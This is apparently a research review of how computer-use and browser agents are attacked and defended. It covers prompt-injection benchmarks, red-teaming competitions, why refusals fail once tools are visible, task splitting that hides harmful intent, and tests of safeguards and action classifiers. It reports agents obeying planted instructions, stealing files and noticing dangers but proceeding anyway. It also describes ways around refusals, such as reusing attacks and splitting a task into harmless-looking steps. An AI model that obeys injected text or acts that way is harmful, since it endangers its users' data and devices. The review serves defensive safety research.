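RedTeamCUA has 864 test cases, which Liao and colleagues made by combining nine ordinary user goals, such as installing software or setting up a project, with 24 attacker goals and wording each combination in four ways. The attacker tries to steal files, tamper with data or disable part of the computer. The attacker can write only where any user could and has no access to the user's instruction, but the planted text matches the kind of task the user is likely to want done on that page, which favours the attacker.

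In the main experiment, the agents started at the planted text, and one success in three runs was enough.

| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with a user who catches every problem | 14.1% | 7.6% |

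Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to follow planted instructions less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was better at carrying them out when it did try. It therefore completed more attacks overall, which left the user worse off.

File theft shows the same gap between attempts and successes. No agent sent a stolen file through the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o attempted 88% of the thefts through the forum. Sending a file through the chat application takes fewer steps, and attacks that used it succeeded up to 33% of the time. An agent that handled websites better would presumably have completed many of the failed thefts.

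Newer models partly support that expectation. On the 50 tasks that agents had to carry out from the beginning, the ASR was 48% for Claude Opus 4, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 (38 of the 46 tasks counted). Opus 4.5 rarely got lost or failed to finish, and it identified the injection in only three cases. Its successor, Opus 4.6, identified far more injections, and the ASR fell to 50%, so a more capable model need not be more dangerous if its developer also improves its resistance.

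The researchers selected these 50 tasks because the attacks had worked against earlier agents, so an average injection would succeed less often. This selection can't explain the rise in success rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (50%) and Opus 4.5. If anything, choosing attacks that had worked on older models should have made those models look more vulnerable.

### Planted text on the screen

Agents that work from screenshots may never read a page's underlying code, so an attacker has to put the instructions where the agent can see them. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 such cases, built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email client and Messenger. The instructions appear in pop-ups, emails or chat messages. A human would usually notice them, but the researchers assume the user has delegated the task and isn't watching. Three language models judged each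 run by majority vote, and they agreed with human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent tried to follow the instructions.

The next table shows how often three of the eight agents attempted the planted task, with the share that completed it in brackets.

| Platform | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | GPT-5, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48% (32%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (97%) |
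| Booking.com | 59% (37%) | 100% (98%) | 100% (84%) |
| BBC News | 19% (17%) | 100% (97%) | 100% (97%) |
| Messenger | 59% (46%) | 23% (17%) | 80% (77%) |
| Email | 39% (37%) | 42% (37%) | 57% (50%) |

Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates in computer use to the protections in Anthropic's framework, which the open-source browser framework lacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the three websites fit this explanation, but its results on Messenger show the opposite pattern. The agents also faced different tasks, which could account for some of the gap. The computer-use agents had 219 cases involving local files and commands, while the browser agents had the other 87, involving an online storage account.

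The attacks don't establish a weakness in vision either, because the planted text is also in the page's code, where a browser agent may have read it. It is safer to conclude that agents obeyed text that a user could plainly see was out of place.

The planted task's resemblance to the user's own task made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked it to summarise them. Replying already involves sending messages, so an instruction to send one more may seem to be part of the job. This is a problem for phone and desktop agents, because people mainly want them for tasks that involve acting on what they read.

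### Two public competitions

Every attack described so far came from a fixed set, but an attacker who sees a refusal can reword the attack and try again. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people did this for $171,800 in prizes. In March and April 2025, they made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in every scenario.

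Direct attacks, in which participants posed as the user, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Indirect attacks, in which they planted text in data the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden text or leaked information, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Safety training seems to have covered hostile users better than hostile documents. However, participants chose their own approach and scenario, so the gap may partly reflect differences in which people and scenarios were involved in each type of attack. The paper also calculates these rates per user session; the overall rate per individual attempt would be about 3.4%.

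*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, limited to planted instructions, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. Attackers could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger, which real attackers rarely would.

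Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. In the eight scenarios with screenshots and mouse control, the average was 3.13%, but the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 16.2%. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded slightly more often in those scenarios (1.1%) than in scenarios where it called tools directly (0.6%). Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

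Opus 4.5 has an ASR of 0.5% in this competition and 83% in RedTeamCUA, because the two measure success differently. RedTeamCUA used attacks that had already worked on other agents, and counted the tasks on which they worked on Opus 4.5. The competition counted every attempt, including first guesses and failed experiments. It also required concealment, which lowered the rate further. Fewer than a quarter of the harmful actions that attackers elicited from Opus 4.5 passed the check on the final message. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

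### How success grows over repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The table applies this formula to three rates from the second competition.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.13% (computer use, all models) | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
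| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The competition's results show that this calculation is too pessimistic for Opus 4.5. The calculation implies that an attacker with a thousand tries would almost certainly beat even the most resistant model. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have beaten it in about 30 scenarios (80%), but they beat it in 13.

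The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Imagine that the success rate is 1% in half of them and zero in the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but no number of tries will ever beat more than half. (Uneven effort would have a similar effect, and participants could choose where to spend their time.)

Repeating the same text gains even less. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their template five times per task and kept the best result, GPT-4o's harm score rose from 70.7% to 83.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 65.1% to 79.7%. If those scores were success probabilities and the tries were independent, five tries would have raised both above 99%. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit, but it suggests that a template that fails on a task once will usually fail on it again.

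Attackers succeed much more often when they can try several different attacks. The organisers of the 2025 competition collected 4,700 successful attacks and reran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten the rate was close to 100% for most models. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not taken part in the competition, so the attacks were not merely tailored to their original targets.

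Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Once someone finds an approach that works, their next try has a better than 0.5% chance of success. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models and found that at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, and one family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios. For a planted instruction, this reuse matters more than the number of tries it took to find, because the attacker can search in private and then put the text in front of thousands of agents.

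A fixed benchmark can't measure how well a model resists attackers who adapt to its responses. It also becomes less useful as developers learn what it contains. But it does expose every model to the same attacks, whereas in a competition a few skilled people produce a large share of the successes and may concentrate on some targets. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it, which makes their ranking of models more credible than the absolute rates.

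Persistence can also be measured by its cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attacks on the safeguards that four 2026 models have against high-risk misuse. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed to break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests did not involve device control, where the safeguards may be weaker.

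## Why safeguards built for chat weaken in device control

Agents often carry out requests that their backbone models refuse in chat, even when nobody has disguised the request. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can be true. The two best known come from a study of chatbots.

### Two hypotheses from chat

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that safety training fails for two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For instance, a user can ask the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. That instruction is harmless by itself, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation.

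The second is mismatched generalization. Capability training covers far more kinds of input than safety training, so a model can follow harmful requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues showed this by encoding 32 harmful requests as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 34% of the requests, compared with 3% in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests because it usually couldn't understand them.

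The evidence for competing objectives was more mixed. GPT-4 complied with seven requests (22%) when it had to open with an enthusiastic phrase and two (6%) when it had to open with a neutral greeting, a difference that could be chance. Claude v1.3 refused every request with either opening. The result was clearer in a second test, where GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests when instructions banned the usual phrases of a refusal and 0% when those instructions were reversed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, partly because the models were proprietary.

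Both hypotheses apply readily to agents. An agent's system prompt usually tells the model to finish the task and reply with an action, so following instructions competes with refusing. CUAHarm's prompt also included no code for a refusal. If refusal training consists mainly of written replies to written requests, clicks and tool calls may fall outside it. Wei and colleagues' examples of mismatch include requests for unusual output formats such as JSON, which agents commonly use for their actions.

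They also argue that larger models won't solve either problem. Larger models gain new skills that safety training must also cover, and the conflict between objectives is part of the training method itself.

### Visible tools and instructions to act

To separate the two effects in agents, researchers have to keep the wording of the request the same and change its surroundings one piece at a time. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, using AgentHarm's tasks and eight openly available models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote each added instruction in three ways and averaged the results. The table gives the average refusal rate across the eight models (calculated from the published rates) and the rates for the models with the largest and smallest drops.

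| What came with the request | Average | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; answer in words | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| A system prompt that encourages tool use, but no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Visible tools; answer in words | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| The same, but the system prompt also asks for a tool call | 69% | 40% | 85% |
| Visible tools and a direct instruction to call one | 53% | 10% | 78% |

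On its own, telling a model that it was an agent barely changed how often it refused. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, even though the models were still supposed to answer in words, and fell again when the prompt asked for a tool call.

On average, visible tools alone account for about 16 points of the 39-point gap, and wording that asks for a tool call accounts for the rest. Rodríguez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gap arises largely when the tools appear. The effect of visible tools fits mismatched generalization, because they make the input less like a chat without giving the model a new reason to comply. The effect of the wording fits competing objectives.

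The scoring method changed at the same point as the tools were introduced, which weakens the comparison. A judge model scored the first two conditions, while software checked the other three for calls to the harmful functions. The software would presumably not flag a model that complied in words but called nothing, so the measured drop is probably smaller than the real one.

BrowserART's findings are harder to reconcile with these results, because its eight commercial models resisted harmful requests about as well with dummy tools as without them. Kumar and colleagues tested large models from 2024, while Rodríguez and colleagues tested smaller open models, with reasoning modes switched off where possible. The effect of visible tools may be weaker in the best-trained models.

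Wording also affects commercial models. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, switching among three system prompts changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of this change comes from the prompt as a whole, which can add safety instructions as well as pressure to act.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a less regular pattern in five open models. They wrote each harmful request in a chat version and a tool version, then counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat. If $T_R$ is the set of these requests, their measure is

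$$\Delta = \frac{\text{number of requests in } T_R \text{ that led to a forbidden tool call}}{\text{number of requests in } T_R}$$

This keeps a model that rarely refuses in chat from distorting the result. $\Delta$ ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3 14B. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

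If competing objectives were the main cause, a system prompt that encouraged tool use should have raised $\Delta$. The prompt raised $\Delta$ in two of the five models, from 25% to 49% in Mistral 7B and from 8% to 18% in Command R, but lowered it in the other three. A safety prompt lowered $\Delta$ in all five, though by only two points in Mistral.

Unlike the chat versions, the tool versions in this study also name specific tools, so some of the measured gap could come from the rewording. Rodríguez and colleagues avoided this by using only requests that don't hint at a particular tool.

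### Harm detected inside the model but not refused

The phone studies provide evidence against another possible explanation, that tools distract a model from noticing that a request is harmful. When researchers asked models about the harmful tasks, the models recognised most of them as harmful. Researchers can test this explanation more directly in open models by reading the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

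The usual method takes the average of these numbers over harmful prompts, $\mu_{\text{harm}}$, and over harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{benign}}$. The difference between them, scaled to length one, is a direction:

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

A new prompt's harm score is how far its numbers lie along $r$. Rodríguez and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart inside the models when tools were present, but a request needed a substantially higher harm score before the models refused it.

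Gupta and colleagues found that tool prompts lowered the score itself in four of their five models. The two findings are compatible, since tools could lower the scores of both harmful and harmless requests and still leave a clear gap between them. The score also predicted behaviour. In a random pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run has the lower score 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

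To test whether the change in score causes unsafe calls rather than only predicting them, Gupta and colleagues then reset the score to its chat value while the model processed the tool prompt. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and less than half in most models. It mainly stopped the model from calling any tool, and seldom led to a safer call. A weakened refusal signal therefore explains part of the gap in these models.

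Refusals that persist when a model is given tools also appear to be easier to break than refusals in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and attacked both versions with an automated search for a text suffix. The attack broke the tool-use refusals more often and in fewer steps. The test covers only open models and one kind of attack, but it is better evidence than AgentHarm's comparison of agents and chatbots, which used a template adapted for agents.

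None of these experiments shows that gaps in training cause the problem, because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what the refusal training contained. One could test this by changing the training. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers trained models on written refusals, with no tool calls, and tested them on 296 other behaviours. In some models, the refusals carried over to decisions about calling a tool, without impairing the harmless behaviours tested. In others, the results were inconclusive. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Still, the successes suggest that models do not treat text and tool calls as entirely separate skills, and that safety training may sometimes generalise beyond its examples.

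### The parts of a browser agent

A scaffold changes much more than a model's list of tools. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o as a plain chatbot and added the parts of the OpenHands browser agent one by one. They ran each of ten harmful requests three times, mostly on imitation websites from BrowserART.

People sorted the runs by how far the agent went. A clear denial means the agent refused and stopped at once, a soft denial means it refused at some point but still acted, and a non-denial means it never refused. Among the non-denials, the researchers also counted workable harmful plans and completed harm. The chatbot gave a clear denial in all 30 runs, while the full agent never refused in 14, or 46.7% (46.6% in one of the paper's figures), and completed the harm in ten. The counts below are calculated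 from the published percentages.

| Configuration | Clear denials (of 30) | Harmful plans (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30 | 0 |
| Chatbot with action instructions | 30 | 0 |
| Goal also in the system prompt | 28 | 2 |
| Goal in the system prompt, all actions planned at once | 25 | 5 |
| Goal in the system prompt, one action at a time | 22 | 8 |
| The same, with page contents and past actions (full agent) | 16 | 10 |
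| Full agent without paraphrasing of the goal | 20 | 10 |
| Full agent on real websites | 3 | 9 |

OpenHands copies the user's goal into the system prompt so that the model doesn't lose track of it during a long task. This alone reduced refusals by only two, but the effect was larger when combined with step-by-step actions. In that setup, the model refused all 30 times when the goal was only in the user's message and 22 times when it was also in the system prompt.

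Chiang and colleagues suggest that refusal training rarely includes harmful goals in the system prompt, which would be a case of mismatched generalization. Competing objectives could explain the result equally well, because developers often train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's message. The goal also appeared twice in this condition, so repetition could have contributed.

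The paper attributes a further weakness to step-by-step action. In the direct comparison, the model refused 25 times when it planned everything first and 22 times when it chose one action at a time. Each request ran three times, so a single request could account for the difference of three runs.

Adding the page and the list of past actions lowered refusals from 22 to 16, a larger change. Workable harmful plans rose only from eight to ten, so most of the runs that stopped refusing still did not produce a workable plan. The researchers added these last, so the experiment can't show whether they would matter in a scaffold that leaves the goal in the user's message.

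OpenHands also has a model paraphrase the user's goal before the agent starts. Removing this step restored four refusals but did not change the number of harmful plans. Chiang and colleagues think a paraphrase can make a harmful request sound milder or add details the user never gave.

The last row shows a test of a different explanation, that agents misbehave because they notice that the websites are fake. If so, they should refuse more often on real websites, but they clearly refused in only 3 runs there, compared with 16 on imitation sites. In another seven runs on real websites, they refused and then acted anyway. They completed the harmful task only once, apparently because the pages were too complicated for them. This suggests that imitation websites don't exaggerate agents' willingness to do harm, though they probably do exaggerate how often a weak agent succeeds.

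These results all come from ten requests and one model from 2024. The gap between 30 refusals and 16 is too large to dismiss, but it is uncertain how much each part contributed.

### Instructions that contain no harm

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tests agents on instructions that look harmless, unlike the openly harmful requests discussed so far. Its benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 handwritten tasks on a Linux desktop. In 159, the danger is already present, for example as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the harm results from doing a routine job, such as sending out a document that contains passwords.

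*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* counts an attack as successful if any of three runs causes harm. By this measure, all six open models tested had an attack success rate above 90%, compared with 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

(The paper's introduction states that the Claude 4.5 models carry out harmful actions on "nearly half the tasks". Only Opus's ASR fits that description. Opus caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, or 30%, so the choice of rule makes a large difference.)

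When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the harmful aim openly, the attack success rate dropped substantially. The filter evidently works on these tasks when the harm is detectable from the instruction itself.

In the failed runs, the Claude models went wrong in three ways. Sometimes they never looked at the harmful material. For example, both models read and trusted a software project's description, then ran the setup script without opening it. Sometimes they were fooled by a disguise, as when Sonnet mistook a fake pop-up for a real system message, though Opus recognised the pop-up as fake. Sometimes they saw the problem and continued, as when Opus copied out an abusive message and then forwarded it.

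The last kind resembles the phone results, where agents wrote down risks and then ignored them. The researchers suggest that safety training covers producing harmful content but not passing it on, which would again be mismatched generalization. Some of these cases are debatable. For example, Opus identified one website as a gambling site and then wrote a strategy guide for it, which many developers might allow.

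### When refusals happen

The OS-BLIND researchers recorded the step at which agents first refused each task, excluding the pop-up tasks. When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. After the fifth step, only one or two tasks were refused at each step. The researchers infer that safety training acts when the model first sees the task, and that the model then enters a kind of execution mode and rarely checks again.

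The timing alone doesn't prove this. If a phishing page is on the screen from the start, a model that recognises it will refuse at once, so the runs that continue will mostly be those in which the model missed the danger. Late refusals would then be rare even if the model checked equally carefully at every step.

In the phone study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4's refusal rate was twice as high over complete runs as at the first step, so refusals after the first step are probably not rare in at least some current agents.

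If agents do become committed to a task, they should be harder to stop once they have done more of the work. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*. They gave eight open models simulated office tasks that paired a legitimate job with an unauthorised request. They froze each task before and after the agent had drafted its work, and let the model continue from each point.

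Their results are inconsistent with a general effect of this kind. They counted the cases in which an agent took the unauthorised action both after a neutral reminder and after a safety reminder. For Qwen3.5 9B, there were 65 such cases from the earlier point and 155 from the later one. The number also rose in the other three Qwen models, but it fell in all four models from other developers. (These are sums of the published counts.)

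### Splitting a task so that no part looks harmful

Some computer-use agents divide the work between two models. An orchestrator breaks the user's request into subtasks, and an operator carries them out on the screen. On OS-BLIND, the attack success rate was 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone and 92.7% when it was the operator and GPT-5 was the orchestrator.

The ASR was still 90.7% when Sonnet had both roles, so GPT-5 isn't the main reason for the increase. The two-model system could take up to 25 steps instead of 15, which gave it more time to do harm, but this can't explain the loss of refusals. Sonnet alone refused 74 of the 300 tasks in all three runs, while the system with Sonnet in both roles refused only two in all three (both counts are calculated from the published rates).

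To find the cause, the researchers chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone but that the system with GPT-5 had never refused. They then tested Sonnet alone on three versions of each task.

| Input to Claude 4.5 Sonnet | ASR |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| GPT-5's complete list of subtasks | 79.1% |
| An instruction that Sonnet reconstructed from the subtasks | 86.1% |

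The researchers conclude that splitting a task hides the user's intent, which Sonnet would otherwise use to recognise that the surroundings are dangerous. The second row complicates this conclusion, because Sonnet received all the subtasks together and still went ahead. Splitting a task can therefore work even when the model sees the whole plan.

The wording may matter more than splitting the request into steps. GPT-5's list replaces a general goal with exact directions, and a model may respond as if somebody had already decided the steps are safe. Chiang and colleagues found that one model's rewording of a goal made another less likely to refuse, which is consistent with this explanation. Separating the two effects would require a test in which a model rewrites the request as a single, equally detailed instruction.

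The way the researchers selected the 43 tasks also exaggerates the effect. Sonnet had refused all of these tasks before, but when the researchers reran them with the original instructions, its ASR was 27.9%. Selection probably inflated the 79.1% in the same way, since the researchers had picked tasks that the system never refused.

A second experiment varied how finely GPT-5, the orchestrator, divided the work. On 80 tasks with 20 steps each, it refused five tasks when each subtask was limited to two steps, five with a limit of five, seven with a limit of ten, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole task at once. The researchers explain that a complete plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, reveals a danger that a single step like "type the username" does not. In some runs with a single handover, the orchestrator replaced the harmful task with a protective one, such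 as reporting a phishing email.

Avoiding fine subdivision of the tasks helped, but the orchestrator and the operator together still refused only 17 of the 80.

### Jailbreak text that stays in the context

A jailbreak usually stays in an agent's input at every step of a task, so it might keep influencing the agent long after the first decision about whether to refuse. In a chatbot, starting a new chat removes the earlier jailbreak from the model's input.

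Wang and colleagues tested this by continuing each frozen task twice, once with the jailbreak text in place and once with neutral text of the same length. The agents never moved on to a new task, so the experiment shows whether a jailbreak still has an effect later in the same task, but not whether that effect carries over to the next one. The paper uses "cross-task" prediction to mean that a statistical model predicts outcomes on tasks it wasn't fitted to.

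The table shows the number of cases in which the agent took the unauthorised action after both kinds of reminder, summed over the two points at which the agents resumed.

| Model | Jailbreak text kept | Jailbreak text replaced | Cases in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 50 | 7 | 380 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 23 | 384 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 12 | 380 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3 | 5 | 384 |
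| Qwen3.5 27B | 9 | 17 | 384 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 54 | 68 | 380 |
| Qwen3 14B | 310 | 341 | 380 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86 | 134 | 380 |

The jailbreak had a clear lasting effect on Mistral Small and Gemma 3. Five of the other six models took the unauthorised action less often with the jailbreak in place. The example jailbreak that Wang and colleagues published is a nearly nonsensical string. The text may have made the five models more suspicious or disrupted their work, as jailbreaks sometimes do in AgentHarm.

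Qwen3 14B took the unauthorised action in about 90% of cases without any jailbreak text. It already follows requests that the system prompt forbids, so a lingering attack can't raise that rate much further.

### How the explanations rank

The order below reflects how well the experiments support each explanation, which isn't the same as how much harm each one accounts for.

| Explanation | Support | Confounded with prompt wording? |
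|---|---|---|
| Visible tools make refusal less likely | Strong in open models, doubtful in large commercial ones | Little |
| Instructions to act compete with refusal | Strong for direct instructions, mixed for general encouragement | Wording is the proposed cause |
| The instruction contains no harm to detect | Strong, but only for users who mean no harm | Partly |
| Another model rewrites or splits the task | Moderate; large effect on a few selected tasks | Yes |
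| Page contents and past actions weaken refusal | Weak; 30 runs of one model | Little |
| Agents stop checking after the first step | Weak; other explanations fit the timing | No |
| Jailbreak text keeps its influence | Weak; true of two models in eight | Little |

The effect of visible tools ranks first because refusals fell in all eight models when tools were visible, even though the request stayed the same. This supports mismatched generalization as a description of how the models behave. The claim that it happens because developers trained the models too little on actions would rank much lower, since only one small training trial supports it.

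The effect of competing objectives is hard to separate from the effect of wording because the prompt creates the competition. A general prompt that encourages tool use had opposite effects on different models, while a direct instruction to call a tool lowered the average refusal rate by another 16 points. When a comparison changes several parts of the prompt at once, as CUAHarm's does between its chat and terminal conditions, we can't separate the prompt's effect from that of the tools.

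## Tests of safeguards added to the agent

Developers who can't rely on a model's own refusals can add another check to the agent or retrain the model on agent tasks. Researchers have tested four kinds of safeguard, which differ in what they inspect and what they need.

| Safeguard | What it inspects or changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard built for chat | The user's request or the model's text | Usually only the text, sometimes the model's internal signals |
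| Action classifier | One proposed click or tap, with the page around it | Labelled examples of risky actions |
| Device-state check | System files and screen contents at each step | Access to the device's system records |
| Refusal training on agent tasks | The model's own choice of actions | The model's weights |

### False alarms over a whole task

A safeguard that checks every step of a task may make an error at any of them. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps, by the same formula as an attacker's chance of success over repeated tries. A filter with a 5% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one with a 1% rate would interrupt about 10%. To interrupt no more than 5% of these tasks, a filter would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

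In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of tasks. A filter might wrongly flag every step of banking tasks and no steps of other tasks. In that extreme case, a 5% error rate per step would interrupt only 5% of tasks. The tests of CUAHarm's monitors can't show what share of harmless tasks would be interrupted, because every task in them was malicious.

### Safeguards built for chat

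Mia and colleagues tested 16 safeguards from the chatbot literature on an agent with retrieval, memory and other tools. They disguised each of 50 harmful requests with nine known jailbreak methods. The table shows the results for six of the safeguards when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answers. The last column comes from a separate set of 250 harmless prompts and includes partial refusals.

| Safeguard | How it works | Average ASR | ASR of the most successful attack | Harmless prompts refused |
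|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifies the input | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the request | 0.7% | 2% | 33.2% |
| JBShield | Detects and adjusts internal signals of harm | 3.6% | 20% | 87.6% |
| SafeProbing | Checks for harm while the model writes | 5.1% | 18% | 6.4% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds safety instructions | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% |
| ICD | Adds example refusals to the prompt | 20.2% | 66% | 7.2% |

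Prompt Guard blocked every attack, but also every harmless prompt, so its 0% attack success rate is not evidence that it can recognise a jailbreak. It may have blocked everything because of a faulty setting in this test.

The ASR with ICD varied widely by attack, which the average does not show. It was 0% for three of the nine attacks, but two of those had almost never worked on the undefended agent either. It was still 66% for AutoDAN, which automatically searches for natural-sounding wording.

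SafeProbing provides the strongest evidence that chat safeguards can protect agents. It cut the average ASR from 34% to 5%, and the agent refused slightly fewer harmless prompts with it than without it. But SafeProbing needs access to the model's internals, so developers can't add it to another company's closed model. Its side effects also depend on the model. With Qwen3.5-4B generating the answers, it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4% to 7.6% and response time from 72 to 141 seconds.

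Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and speed into one score. The agent with no added safeguard ranked second on this score with Llama and third with Qwen. But the score used only plain harmful prompts, which both models already refused more than 96% of the time, so it doesn't measure how well safeguards stop jailbreaks.

All the jailbreak results in the table come from one small model from 2024. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote a harmful answer, and no agent clicked or tapped anything. The results show that some chat safeguards can protect the text an agent writes, but not how well the same safeguards would judge its actions.

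Another experiment came closer to testing actions. Mia and colleagues attacked the agent's plans, memory or prompts on AgentHarm tasks. Self-Eval, which has a model check the text for harm, cut the final ASR to 0% under all three attacks. But under the attack on planning, 94% of the plans were unsafe, compared with 91% without Self-Eval. Unsafe tool use was 79% with Self-Eval and 68% without it, though each condition had fewer than 80 tool calls. Self-Eval also increased the delay from 122 to 503 seconds.

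The safeguards probably acted only on the final answer. A separate model chose the tools, and in the timing data that step took about as long with every safeguard as with none. The result therefore doesn't prove that a chat classifier would fail if it inspected tool calls.

AgentHazard provides more direct evidence that chat classifiers transfer poorly, since four of them flagged at most 27% of its harmful task descriptions.

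### Classifiers trained on actions

Clicking the same kind of button can be harmless on one page and irreversible on another, so an action classifier has to predict what a click will do. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites to train such classifiers. Annotators explored each site for up to an hour and gave every action one of three labels.

SAFE actions, such as following a link or typing a review without posting it, have no lasting effect. LOW actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible effects on the user alone. HIGH actions, such as posting the review, sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible consequences.

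The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images, on 1,982 of these actions. The model predicts the label from the label definitions and a screenshot with a box around the button or field. Four tests measured how well it performed on unfamiliar material.

| Test | Actions | Accuracy, before → after training | HIGH actions caught, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
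| New actions on familiar websites | 495 | 39.0% → 86.7% | 20.2% → 83.2% |
| New websites in familiar fields | 650 | 42.8% → 87.8% | 21.1% → 90.2% |
| Rarely visited websites | 143 | 26.6% → 84.6% | 14.0% → 86.0% |
| New fields (social and entertainment) | 1,669 | 38.3% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 66.8% |

Zheng and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 37% to 80% in accuracy and from 20% to 76% in the share of HIGH actions caught. The 37% matches a plain average of the four tests, while the 80% matches an average weighted by test size, but accuracy rises by at least 41 points by either method. Training on these labels also mattered more than model size. Without it, GPT-4o caught 24% to 55% of the HIGH actions, depending on the test and the input format.

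The trained model still missed a third of the HIGH actions in fields it had not seen before. Of the four results, this is the most relevant to a general-purpose agent, because its users may send it anywhere. Zheng and colleagues consider the model too unreliable for high-stakes use, and point out that even a classifier that caught 95% of risky actions would miss one in 20.

The main results don't include the rate at which the model mistakes a SAFE action for a HIGH one, so they don't show how often it would interrupt a harmless task. The error analysis suggests that such mistakes recur. The model tended to flag intermediate steps of a passport application, although only the final "Submit" has a legal effect. It also flagged a "Checkout" button that only opened the next page. A user who also wanted warnings about LOW actions would face many more interruptions, since changing a language setting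 counts as LOW.

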